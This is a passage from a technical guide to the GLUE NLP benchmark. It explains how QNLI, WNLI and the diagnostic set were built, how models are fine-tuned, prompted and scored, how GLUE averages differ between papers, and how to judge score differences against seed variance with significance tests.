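3. Keep every pair in which the most similar sentence is not the one with the answer. The question and the first sentence form such a pair, with the label "not entailment".
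4. Add an equal number of cases in which the sentence with the answer is the most similar, but another sentence is a close second. These have the label "entailment".

This description seems to mean that each pair joins a question to the sentence most similar to it, and that half of those sentences contain the answer. If so, choosing the most similar sentence in the paragraph, which would often work on SQuAD, doesn't help. A classifier can still do fairly well with simple word information. At launch, one that received only averaged word vectors scored 72.1% on the test set, compared with 79.8% for the best baseline and about 50% for guessing.

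QNLI is an entailment task only in a loose sense, since a question cannot be true or false. Its "entailment" label means that the sentence contains the answer to the question. A QNLI score cannot be converted into a SQuAD score, because a QNLI model classifies one sentence at a time, never has to locate the answer, and must handle sentences that do not contain it.

The GLUE team replaced the first release of QNLI because an artifact of how the data were made let developers treat the task as an easier one. The team did not specify the easier task in its note on the change. It may have been choosing the better of two sentences for the same question, which is easier than judging each sentence alone if exactly one must be right. QNLI scores from 2018 may come from the first release, so they need checking before being compared with later ones.

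### WNLI: what does the pronoun refer to?

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, written so that changing a word or phrase changes what the pronoun refers to. In "Bill passed the half-empty plate to John because he was full", "he" refers to Bill, but changing "full" to "hungry" makes it refer to John. The two versions have almost the same words, so counting which words tend to occur together should not be enough to find the answer.

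To make WNLI, the GLUE team replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn. One sentence thus becomes two examples, both of which are in the copy of the training data on Hugging Face:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Bill passed the half-empty plate to John because he was full." | "Bill was full." | Entailment |
| The same sentence | "John was full." | Not entailment |

Some of the substitutions are clumsy. One hypothesis begins "mother was careful not to disturb her", and another has "regular" where it should have "regulate". In the original challenge, a system chooses between the candidates, but in WNLI it judges each hypothesis separately, so it can accept both "Bill was full" and "John was full" and still get one of the two right.

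A model that memorises the training examples is likely to get related development examples wrong. The training file contains the "hungry" version of the sentence with the hypothesis "John was hungry", labelled entailment. Suppose the development set contained the same premise with "Bill was hungry", labelled "not entailment". With only 635 training examples, a model can easily learn to answer "entailment" whenever it sees this premise, whatever the hypothesis, and it would then get the development example wrong. Swapping the two examples would not help, because the two hypotheses for a sentence normally have opposite labels, so the label memorised for one is wrong for the other.

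*SuperGLUE* reports that this happens often in the real data. Two of the shared networks in GLUE's launch baselines each got 7 of the 71 development examples right (9.9%), so reversing all their answers would have raised their scores to 90.1%.

A WNLI development score far below 50% is most likely a sign of memorisation, but reversed labels in the developer's code would produce a similar score. This mistake is easy to make because the Hugging Face copy of WNLI uses 1 for entailment, while the GLUE data card uses 0 for entailment in the diagnostic set.

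The test examples are new and based on fiction books, so the development score is a poor guide to the test score. By mid-2019, developers had raised test accuracy to 90.4% by generating extra training examples. SuperGLUE includes a new version of the task in which the training, development and test sets share no sentences.

### The diagnostic set

The diagnostic set is meant to show where a model goes wrong. It has about 1,100 examples (1,104 in the copy distributed by TensorFlow) and uses the same three labels as MNLI. It has no training data, so developers use the model they trained on MNLI to predict the labels.

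To make each example, the GLUE team looked for a real sentence in news, Wikipedia, academic papers or the discussion site Reddit that could illustrate a particular point of language. They made a pair of sentences from it by editing it in two ways, changing as little as possible. They then labelled the pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", so the label is neutral. In the other direction the label is entailment, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one that wasn't flying. A model that only measures how similar the sentences are cannot label both directions correctly.

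Each example has one or more tags for the linguistic phenomena it illustrates. The 33 tags fall into four broad categories, and an example can have tags from more than one category.

| Category | Examples | Tags | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 368 | 7 | "I recognize that X" entails X, but "I believe that X" does not |
| Sentence structure | 424 | 12 | "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke", but not "Jake broke" |
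| Logic | 364 | 12 | "I have no pet squirrels" entails "I have no happy pet squirrels", but not "I have no pets" |
| Knowledge | 284 | 2 | Hikes around Mt. Fuji are hikes in Japan, but not in Nepal |

The team also checked whether the labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone. They trained two simple classifiers on hypotheses without premises, one using SNLI and the other using MNLI. On the diagnostic set, the classifiers got 32.7% and 36.4% of the labels right, which is close to chance.

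The labels are unbalanced, with 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction, so the team scored the set with R₃, a version of the Matthews correlation for three labels. Let *a* be the share of correct answers, *pₖ* the share of the model's answers that have label *k*, and *tₖ* the share of examples whose true label is *k*. Then

R₃ = (*a* − Σ *pₖtₖ*) / √[(1 − Σ *pₖ*²)(1 − Σ *tₖ*²)]

The sum in the numerator is the accuracy to expect if the model's answers were unrelated to the true labels. A perfect model scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a model that always gives the same label counts as 0. If a model uses the three labels in the same proportions as the answer key, an R₃ of 0.28 corresponds to about 53% correct answers, 0.42 to about 62%, and 0.80 to about 87%.

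On the diagnostic set, the best launch baseline, a network with attention and ELMo trained on MNLI alone, scored 0.28. The corresponding shared network scored only 0.22, although it had the highest average on the main tasks. By mid-2019, when the best systems had already passed the human average on GLUE, the top diagnostic score was 0.42. Six language-processing researchers scored 0.80 on a sample of 100 examples. Their score is a rough estimate of expert performance, while the human baseline for the nine main tasks comes from non-experts.

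The scores for each tag show that the early models relied on surface patterns. The best launch baseline scored 0.85 on sentences with words like "all", where the word itself often suggests the answer. It scored −0.26 on examples that depend on whether a modifier narrows what a sentence is about. For instance, someone who has finished all the homework due today may still have other homework.

Wang and colleagues also looked at errors on sentences with words like "no". Removing a word normally makes a statement more general, so "I have a pet squirrel" entails "I have a pet". Words like "no" reverse this, so the shorter sentence entails the longer one. Models with attention had learned to treat a removed word as a sign of entailment, and did so even in these sentences. In 2019 *SuperGLUE* reported clear progress on double negation, but the best models still did worse than chance on some tags,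 including the one for words like "no".

SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set but merged neutral and contradiction so that models trained on RTE could be tested on it. On this two-label version, the large BERT model scored 0.23 after training on RTE and 0.38 when it was trained on MNLI first. Crowdworkers scored 0.77, with an accuracy of 88%. The improvement from MNLI suggests that part of BERT's low score came from RTE's small training set. These scores can't be compared with the three-label scores. Both sets of scores date from 2018 and 2019, so they don't show what current models can do.

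The diagnostic set can help someone testing a new fine-tuning method find a loss that doesn't show in the MNLI average. The GLUE team recommended comparing different models on the same category and advised against comparing one model's scores across categories, because the choice of examples within each is somewhat arbitrary. Scores for single tags need particular caution, because many of the 33 tags probably cover only a few dozen examples and the two directions of a pair are not independent. A copy of the set on Hugging Face has no labels, so developers who use it have to upload predictions to GLUE's server to get a score.

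## Running GLUE and computing the score

Most people who run GLUE today fine-tune an encoder model separately on each task and then combine the task scores. The procedure for one task has six steps:

1. Format the text. BERT's input starts with a special marker, and a separator marker divides the two sentences of a pair. The model also adds a learned vector to each word piece to show which sentence it belongs to. CoLA and SST-2 have single sentences, so the second place stays empty. Other models use other markers, and it is safest to let the model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into word pieces) insert them.
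2. Add an output layer. In BERT, this layer turns the representation of the starting marker into one score per label. MNLI needs three scores, STS-B needs a single number, and the other tasks need two scores.
3. Fine-tune the model and the new layer on the task's training set.
4. Repeat with different settings and keep those that do best on the development set.
5. Use the resulting model to predict the answers for the test set, or for the development set if the results will come from there.
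6. Upload the test predictions for all nine tasks to GLUE's server, or compute the scores on the development set.

For tasks with labels, fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss based on the probabilities it gives the labels. If the output layer gives label *k* the score *sₖ*, the model's probability for that label is exp(*sₖ*) divided by the sum of exp(*sⱼ*) over all labels *j*. The loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. For example, scores of 2.0 for "entailment" and 0.5 for "not entailment" give probabilities of 82% and 18%, so the loss is 0.20 if the correct label is "entailment" and 1.70 if it is "not entailment". STS-B has no labels, so developers usually minimise the squared difference between the model's number and the human rating.

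In Hugging Face's copy of GLUE, the label codes for WNLI are the reverse of those for RTE and QNLI, so the codes need checking before any training.

### Choosing the settings

The main settings are the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples each step uses) and the number of epochs (passes through the training set). Devlin and colleagues varied only the learning rate. Later papers searched more widely, including *RoBERTa* (2019), which trained BERT's design for longer on more text, and *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which introduced the Ettin encoders. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested two new encoders with one of the most recent protocols.

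| Source | Learning rates tried | Batch sizes | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | 2 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 3 |
| *RoBERTa* (development results) | 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 16, 32 | Up to 10, with early stopping |
| *Seq vs Seq* | 1 to 10 × 10⁻⁵ | 16, 32 | 1 to 4 for MNLI, SST-2 and RTE; 2 to 12 for the rest |
| Park and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 for the four large tasks; 16, 32, 64 for the small ones | 1 to 3 for large tasks; 2, 5 or 10 for small ones |

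Early stopping ends a run when the development score stops improving. Park and colleagues also cut inputs off at 128 word pieces. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of steps, then lowered it linearly.

Someone who can do only one run per task can start from the settings in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), which come from a search reported in the ModernBERT paper, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024). Each task uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ or 8 × 10⁻⁵. The maximum number of epochs is 1 for MNLI, 2 for SST-2 and QNLI, 3 for RTE, 5 for CoLA, and 10 for MRPC, STS-B and QQP. These values suited ModernBERT, so another encoder may well need different ones.

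Models are harder to train reliably on small tasks. With a batch size of 32, three epochs are about 36,800 steps on MNLI but only 234 on RTE. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) compared settings on RTE by training 25 models with each. Training for more epochs with bias correction gave the best results. Bias correction is a part of the Adam training algorithm that compensates for running averages that start at zero. With only three epochs, turning it off clearly lowered the scores.

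For MRPC and STS-B as well as RTE, many recent recipes train the model on MNLI first, then fine-tune it on the target task with a new output layer. *Seq vs Seq*, the ModernBERT paper and Park and colleagues all do this.

A large search makes the development score too optimistic. Park and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings on each small task with four random seeds, for a total of 216 runs per task. With 18 runs for each large task, one model needs 936 runs in all. For the small tasks, they took the best score for each seed and reported the median of the four. *Seq vs Seq* tried 160 combinations and reported the best score on each task. Both papers used the development set to choose the settings and to produce the published results.

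*Not all layers are equally as important* (2023) avoids this by choosing the stopping point on 10% of the training data and keeping the public development set for the final score. But 10% of RTE's training set is only 249 examples, so the choice will be noisy. The paper calls the public development set its "test set", so a column headed "test" does not always hold results from GLUE's server.

### Submitting to the server

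An upload has to include predictions for WNLI, even if the developer has no useful model for it. Wang and colleagues replaced their baselines' WNLI predictions with the most common label.

It is unclear whether the server still accepts submissions. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page from a third-party benchmark tracker, reports very few new leaderboard entries since 2022. But *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) mentions choosing a model on the development set for "final test submission". This is only weak evidence that the server still works, because the paper covers five tasks and a complete entry needs nine. Anyone who needs test scores can check by trying an upload before planning a study around them.

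Most researchers who compare encoders now report development-set scores instead. These are free to compute and have no daily limit, so developers can also tune their models to them.

### Testing a generative model

A generative model can also be fine-tuned the same way. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on all nine tasks with a lightly modified copy of Hugging Face's GLUE script, for six epochs with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only the last word piece's representation depends on the whole input, and the output layer should use that representation.

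Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights unchanged and describe the task in a prompt. The developer writes a template with places for the sentences, fills it in for each example and converts the model's response into a label. The prompt can include a few solved examples, which should come from the training set.

The developer can get the label by letting the model write an answer and searching the text for a label, or by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. Park and colleagues used probabilities for six question-answering benchmarks outside GLUE. They ended their prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the option letters at the next position. For yes-or-no questions, they added up the probabilities of several forms of each answer, such as "Yes" and "true".

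Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different forms can change the result. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 30%, "Yes" 15%, "no" 35% and "No" 5%. A program that compares only the lower-case words will record "no", but the combined probability is 45% for "yes" and 40% for "no". Longer answers are also at a disadvantage, because their probability is a product over more word pieces. Single-piece answers such as "yes" and "no" are therefore easier to compare fairly than "equivalent" and "not equivalent".

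When a model answers in free text, its score depends on how unclear answers are handled. Suppose a model gets 230 of RTE's 277 development examples clearly right and 33 clearly wrong, and answers the other 14 with something like "it depends". Its accuracy is 83.0% if the unclear answers count as errors and 87.5% if the developer leaves them out. If the program reads them all as "not entailment", and that is the correct label for 10 of the 14, the accuracy is 86.6%. Counting unclear answers as errors and reporting how many there were is the most transparent choice.

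The wording of a prompt matters because a prompted model has to infer GLUE's labeling standards from it, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn them from thousands of training examples. If the prompt for MRPC asks whether two sentences mean *exactly* the same, a model that follows it carefully will reject many pairs that MRPC's raters accepted.

For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowdworkers to do the GLUE tasks after reading short instructions and seeing 20 examples. They found it hard to write concise instructions for QQP that matched the labels. A prompted model's low score on QQP may therefore reflect a poor description of the task more than a weak model.

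A model's familiarity with the prompt's format can also affect its score. Park and colleagues found that changing the mixture of pretraining data barely affected their encoders' scores after fine-tuning. They suspect that the mixture mainly changes which words a model tends to predict, and so how good it appears when prompted. This possibility is a good reason to keep prompted and fine-tuned results in separate tables. A developer who tries many prompts on the development set and reports the best result is also tuning to that set, as in a search over training settings.

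### The metrics

Four counts are enough to compute every metric for a task with two labels. For CoLA, with "acceptable" as the positive label, they are:

- true positives (TP): acceptable sentences that the model accepts
- false negatives (FN): acceptable sentences that it rejects
- false positives (FP): unacceptable sentences that it accepts
- true negatives (TN): unacceptable sentences that it rejects

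Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's positive answers that are right

Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the positive examples that the model finds

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose a model gets these results on CoLA's 1,043 development sentences:

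| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (721) | 680 | 41 |
| Unacceptable (322) | 110 | 212 |

Its accuracy is 892/1,043 = 85.5%. For the Matthews correlation, the numerator is 680 × 212 − 110 × 41 = 139,650 and the denominator is √(790 × 721 × 322 × 253), or about 215,412. The result is 0.65, which a GLUE table shows as 65.

The accuracy overstates how well the model performs, because accepting every sentence would already give 69.1%. This model accepts 34% of the unacceptable sentences. F1 would overstate its performance even more, at 90.0, but would fall to 73.7 if "unacceptable" were the positive label. The Matthews correlation is the same whichever label is positive. If a model always gives the same answer, the correlation is undefined because its denominator is zero, and the score is set to 0 by convention.

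CoLA is scored by Matthews correlation, so its points are not equivalent to accuracy points. If the model rejected ten more of the unacceptable sentences, its accuracy would rise by 1.0 point and its Matthews correlation by 2.5 points.

For MRPC and QQP, where the positive label means "same meaning", the task score is the average of accuracy and F1. If 68% of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, a program that labels every pair a paraphrase has an accuracy of 68%. Its precision is 0.68 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.68 / 1.68 = 0.81, and its task score is (68 + 81) / 2, or about 75. One of GLUE's launch baselines, the single-task network with attention and ELMo, scored about the same on the test set, with an accuracy of 68.8 and an F1 of 80.2. An MRPC score in the mid-seventies is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the task.

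STS-B uses two correlations between the model's ratings *xᵢ* and the human ratings *yᵢ*. With *x̄* and *ȳ* as the two averages, the Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²]

It is 1 when the model's ratings lie on a rising straight line against the human ones. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the ratings, so only their order matters. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

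*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*dᵢ*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of pair *i* and *n* is the number of pairs. Suppose people rate four pairs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 4.5. The order is perfect, so Spearman is 1, but the spacing is wrong and Pearson is only 0.80. The task score would be 90.

### From task scores to the GLUE score

The GLUE score gives each task the same weight, however many examples or metrics it has. Nangia and Bowman list the test results of BERT-large, the 340-million-weight version of BERT:

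| Task | Reported results | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | 85.4 accuracy, 89.3 F1 | 87.35 |
| STS-B | 87.6 Pearson, 86.5 Spearman | 87.05 |
| QQP | 89.3 accuracy, 72.1 F1 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | 86.7 matched, 85.9 mismatched | 86.3 |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| RTE | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |

The task scores add up to 724.7, and dividing by nine gives 80.5. Averaging all 13 reported numbers would give 82.0, because the tasks with two results would count double. Equal weighting also gives the small tasks a lot of influence. One more correct answer on WNLI's test set raises the GLUE score by almost 0.08 points.

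### Why two GLUE averages may not be comparable

Many published averages follow other rules. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) calls it standard to leave out WNLI. Park and colleagues use accuracy alone for MRPC and QQP and Pearson correlation for STS-B, while *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (2023) uses F1 alone for MRPC and QQP and Spearman correlation for STS-B. *Expert Pyramid Tuning* (2026) lists accuracy alone for MRPC but both accuracy and F1 for QQP.

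Applying different rules to BERT-large's test results shows how much they matter. Every row below uses the same predictions.

| Rule | Average |
|---|---|
| Official: nine tasks, paired results averaged first | 80.5 |
| Official, but without WNLI | 82.5 |
| Without WNLI; F1 only, Spearman only; the two MNLI results as separate tasks | 82.1 |
| Without WNLI; accuracy only, Pearson only; MNLI matched only | 83.4 |
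| CoLA, MRPC, MNLI, QNLI and RTE only | 79.4 |

Devlin and colleagues published the 82.1 average, which can be reproduced only by counting the two MNLI results separately. The 83.4 follows Park and colleagues' rule. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from QQP, where BERT-large's accuracy is 17 points higher than its F1. Using only the matched MNLI result changes BERT-large's eight-task average by just 0.05 points.

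Switching from the test set to the development set also changes the average. *RoBERTa* lists development results for BERT-large that average about 84 over eight tasks. Park and colleagues' table gives 85.2, taken from an earlier paper on another encoder, MosaicBERT. A new model with a development average of 85 is therefore roughly level with BERT-large, but comparing it with BERT-large's official test score of 80.5 would wrongly suggest a lead of more than four points.

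Similar scores can be just as misleading. RoBERTa's official score in July 2019 was 88.5, and its average in Park and colleagues' table is 88.9. The official score covers nine test sets and combines the predictions of five to seven models per task, while the average covers eight development sets and uses single models. For the official entry, the RoBERTa team also had the model rank candidate sentences in QNLI, which they acknowledged makes the task much simpler. RoBERTa scored 98.9 on the QNLI test set that way and 94.7 on the development set with ordinary classification.

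Systems can also differ in the training data they use for each task. BigBird, a version of BERT trained on all the sentence-pair tasks together, scored 83.9 on GLUE in Nangia and Bowman's comparison, 3.4 points above BERT-large. Its RTE score was 15 points higher, which accounts for about half of that lead. Multi-task training probably explains much of the RTE gain. Models fine-tuned on RTE from an MNLI checkpoint get a similar advantage, even if their papers describe the fine-tuning as single-task.

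Even when two averages follow the same rules, one task can account for most of the difference between them. Park and colleagues took an encoder trained to fill in blanks and briefly trained it to spot words that another model had replaced. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while the average of the other seven tasks rose from 91.2 to 91.7. The eight-task average therefore rose by 1.7 points, and CoLA accounted for about three-quarters of that gain. Spotting a word that does not fit is close to CoLA's task of judging whether a sentence is acceptable, so the gain is weak evidence of the encoder's general quality.

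A table of GLUE results should therefore state:

- whether the scores come from the development or the test set, and which data the developer used to choose the settings
- which tasks the average includes, and in particular whether WNLI is among them
- which metrics it uses for MRPC, QQP and STS-B, and which MNLI sets
- the score on every task, next to the majority-class baseline
- whether each task had its own model, whether any started from MNLI, and whether several models voted
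- how many settings and random seeds the developer tried, and whether the result is a best, median or average score
- for prompted models, the full prompt, the accepted answers, the parsing rule and the number of unclear answers
- which competitors' scores come from other papers

Rerunning at least one competing model is a useful check on copied scores. Park and colleagues reran two Ettin encoders and got averages within 0.2 points of the published ones.

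## Telling a real difference from noise

Suppose method A scores 87.0 on RTE's development set and method B scores 84.8. Chance could produce that gap in two ways. Training involves random choices, so the same method produces a somewhat different model each time it runs. The development set is also only a sample, and a different 277 examples would have given both methods different scores. Averaging over more training runs reduces the variation from training, but reducing the variation from sampling requires a larger set of examples.

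### How much the random seed matters

Fine-tuning BERT starts with random values in the new output layer and presents the training examples in a random order. Both are determined by numbers called random seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times and changed only the seeds. For MRPC, RTE and CoLA, they combined 25 seeds for the output layer with 25 for the data order, which gave 625 runs per task. For SST-2, they used 15 of each, which gave 225 runs.

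| Task | Standard deviation across runs, in points | Best run | Earlier published results for BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 6.1 | 91.4 | 88.0 and 90.7 |
| RTE | 6.9 | 77.3 | 70.0 and 70.4 |
| CoLA | 10.1 | 67.6 | 60.6 and 62.1 |
| SST-2 | 0.3 | 95.1 | 92.5 and 93.2 |

The output layer holds about 2,000 of the model's 340 million weights, yet its starting values affected scores about as much as the order of the training data did. On MRPC, the best BERT run beat the published scores of three newer models, including RoBERTa's 90.9. A reader who saw only those scores would conclude that BERT was the better model for this task.

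The spread on the three small tasks is large partly because some runs failed and scored near the majority-class baseline. On MRPC and RTE the scores form two clusters, one of ordinary runs and one of failures, so the standard deviation of 6.9 on RTE is a poor measure of how much ordinary runs differ.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, repeated the exercise with RoBERTa-large and five seeds. The standard deviation was only 0.07 points on QQP and 0.16 on QNLI. (The paper calls these figures variances, but its formula gives standard deviations.) On SuperGLUE's copy of RTE, the standard deviation was 18.2 and the average accuracy was 69.6, although the same model averaged 84.0 on GLUE's copy. Failed runs are probably the reason, since three runs at 84 and two near 50 would give an average of about 70 and a standard deviation of about 17.

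Zhou and colleagues found no sign that the seed 42 works better than others, though many developers use it and some believe it does. They also cite a survey of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which relied on a single fixed seed.

### Why the best run gives an inflated score

Keeping the best of many seeds selects for luck, just as keeping the best of many settings does. The effect can be large on RTE. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the smaller version of BERT was fine-tuned repeatedly, two runs from the same pretrained model gave the same answer on only 74% of RTE's examples. Because RTE has two labels, exactly one of the two runs is right on each of the other 26%.

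Even if all the runs would be equally accurate on an unlimited supply of new examples, the gap between two of them on 277 examples would have a standard deviation of √(0.26/277), or about 3.1 points. The part of this variation specific to each run has a standard deviation of 3.1/√2, or about 2.2 points. If it follows a normal distribution, the best of five runs will on average score 2.5 points above the true accuracy, and the best of 20 will score 4 points above it. Researchers who report the best of 20 seeds for their own method and the best of five for a competing method would therefore show an average lead of about 1.5 points even if their method were no better.

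Choosing the best checkpoint has the same effect. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and a developer who tests ten per epoch for three epochs gives each run 30 chances to score well. Dodge and colleagues found that the expected best score rose with both the number of checkpoints tested and the number of runs. On all four tasks, it was still rising at the largest number of runs they tried.

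Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, split the development sets of the small tasks in half, chose the best run on one half and used the other half as a test set. The expected test score fell once they chose among too many runs. They recommend choosing among five or ten.

It is still fine to train many models and keep the best one for use. Dodge and colleagues found a way to do this with less computation, by starting many runs and dropping the weak ones early. Given enough computation for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan they found was to start 41, pause them after 30% of training, and finish only the 11 most promising. But the developer then needs examples that played no part in the choice to find out how good the chosen model is.

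### Why runs fail, and how to prevent it

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* found that small datasets cause failed runs because the usual three epochs amount to very few training steps. The team cut the training sets of CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 examples each, and many more runs failed when trained for three epochs. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full datasets would have taken, only one of 75 runs failed. Researchers had usually blamed dataset size itself or catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned in pretraining, but the paper found that neither was the cause.

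The failed models did forget, but as a result of the failure. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of 50%. They had never learned the new task, so learning it could not have caused the forgetting. The team saw vanishing gradients instead. A gradient determines how each weight should change, and in failed runs the gradients almost disappeared in the lower layers of the network, so those layers hardly learned.

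Zhang and colleagues traced most of the failures to missing bias correction in the Adam optimizer. BERT's original code left the correction out, and several popular software libraries copied the omission. Without the correction, 24 of 50 runs on RTE ended below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing.

The correction matters most on small tasks because it mainly affects early steps. With Adam's usual settings, it multiplies the size of step *t* by

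√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

At step 10 this factor is 0.15, so uncorrected steps are 6.5 times as large as they should be. At step 234, the end of a three-epoch run on RTE, it is 0.46, and uncorrected steps are still more than twice the proper size. On MNLI the factor is close to 1 for most of the run.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* recommends bias correction, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 20 epochs on small datasets. The table compares this recipe with the original one for BERT-large, with 25 seeds each. MRPC scores are F1 only.

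| Recipe | Result | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 epochs | Mean | 50.9 | 84.0 | 45.6 |
| | Standard deviation | 4.5 | 3.9 | 25.6 |
| | Best run | 67.5 | 91.2 | 64.6 |
| Recommended, 20 epochs | Mean | 67.3 | 90.3 | 62.1 |
| | Standard deviation | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| | Best run | 71.1 | 91.7 | 65.3 |

The best run hardly improved on either MRPC or CoLA, but the mean rose by 6 points on MRPC and 16 on CoLA. Reporting only the best runs would have hidden almost all of the benefit. The remaining spread has another source, because runs that fit the training data almost perfectly still differ in development-set accuracy.

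The team saw no such instability in the smaller version of BERT, and RoBERTa-large benefited less from bias correction. Someone using a newer encoder may never have this problem, but it still affects how to read older comparisons. Several published methods were meant to make fine-tuning more stable, but most of their gains shrank when Zhang and colleagues retested them with bias correction. One method, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values, scored 69.6 on RTE, compared with 69.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. Training on MNLI first still helped, raising the score to 81.8. Before crediting a new method with an improvement, a reader should check that its developers trained the baseline properly.

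### Pretraining has seeds too

Most papers fine-tune a single public copy of a pretrained model, which itself came from one random run. Sellam and colleagues, at Google, pretrained the smaller version of BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all the models. Changing the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed reduced agreement between two models from 93.6% to 90.1% on MNLI, and by one or two points on most other GLUE tasks. The effect can be much larger on unusual examples, such as those in HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts.

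When a paper compares two ways of fine-tuning the same public model, pretraining seeds affect only how far the result generalises beyond that model. But a single model from each pretraining recipe is weak evidence that one recipe is better than another. Few groups have the computing power to train more, since each of the 25 runs took four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

The team also published a way to take seeds and test examples into account together, called the Multi-Bootstrap. To compare two methods that share the same seeds, it works as follows:

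1. Draw a random sample of the seeds, with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice and others not at all. Draw a sample of the test examples in the same way.
2. Compute each method's average score on these seeds and examples, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The spread of the differences shows how uncertain the result is, and the share of them below zero is the p-value for the claim that the new method is better.

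Sellam and colleagues used this procedure with five seeds to test whether two million steps of pretraining are better than one million. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, with a p-value below 0.001. On RTE it rose by more, from 64.4% to 65.5%, but the p-value was 0.14, so the result is compatible with no improvement. In a separate experiment on gender bias, the p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the examples and 0.132 when they resampled both.

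### How precise is a score?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The aim is to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole pool. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of that estimate is

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. On RTE's development set, one example is worth 0.36 points. At an accuracy of 85% the standard error is 2.1 points, so the interval runs from about 81% to 89%. On MNLI's matched development set, with 9,815 examples, the standard error at the same accuracy is 0.36 points.

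The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Some GLUE tasks probably violate this, since MNLI's writers produced three hypotheses for each premise and many QNLI questions concern the same Wikipedia paragraph. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit. On one reading test outside GLUE, the clustered errors were three times as large as those from the simple formula, and on another they were only 10% larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites recent work by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

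The formula doesn't apply to F1, the Matthews correlation or the correlations for STS-B, because they are not simple averages over examples. A developer can instead resample the examples many times and measure how much the score varies.

### McNemar's test

To compare two models, it would be wasteful to treat their scores as unrelated numbers. Both models answered the same questions, and most questions are easy for both or hard for both. Only the questions on which exactly one model is right carry information about which is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, uses just those. If *b* is the number of examples that only model A gets right and *c* the number that only model B gets right, the statistic is

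χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the statistic exceeds that threshold.

Take the two RTE scores from the start, and suppose that they belong to two models that compare like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
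|---|---|---|
| A right | 229 | 12 |
| A wrong | 6 | 30 |

Model A gets 241 of the 277 examples right and model B gets 235, a gap of 2.2 points. They disagree on 18 examples, of which A gets 12 right and B gets 6. McNemar's statistic is therefore (12 − 6)² / 18 = 2.0, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. An exact test, which is more reliable with so few disagreements, also finds no significant difference, since 18 tosses of a fair coin would split 12 to 6 or more unevenly about 24% of the time. With 18 disagreements, A would have to be right on at least 14 for the difference to be significant, a lead of 3.6 points.

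The more the two models disagree, the larger the lead has to be. If they disagreed on 26% of the examples, as two runs of the smaller BERT did, there would be about 71 disagreements and the lead would have to be 17 examples, or 6.1 points.

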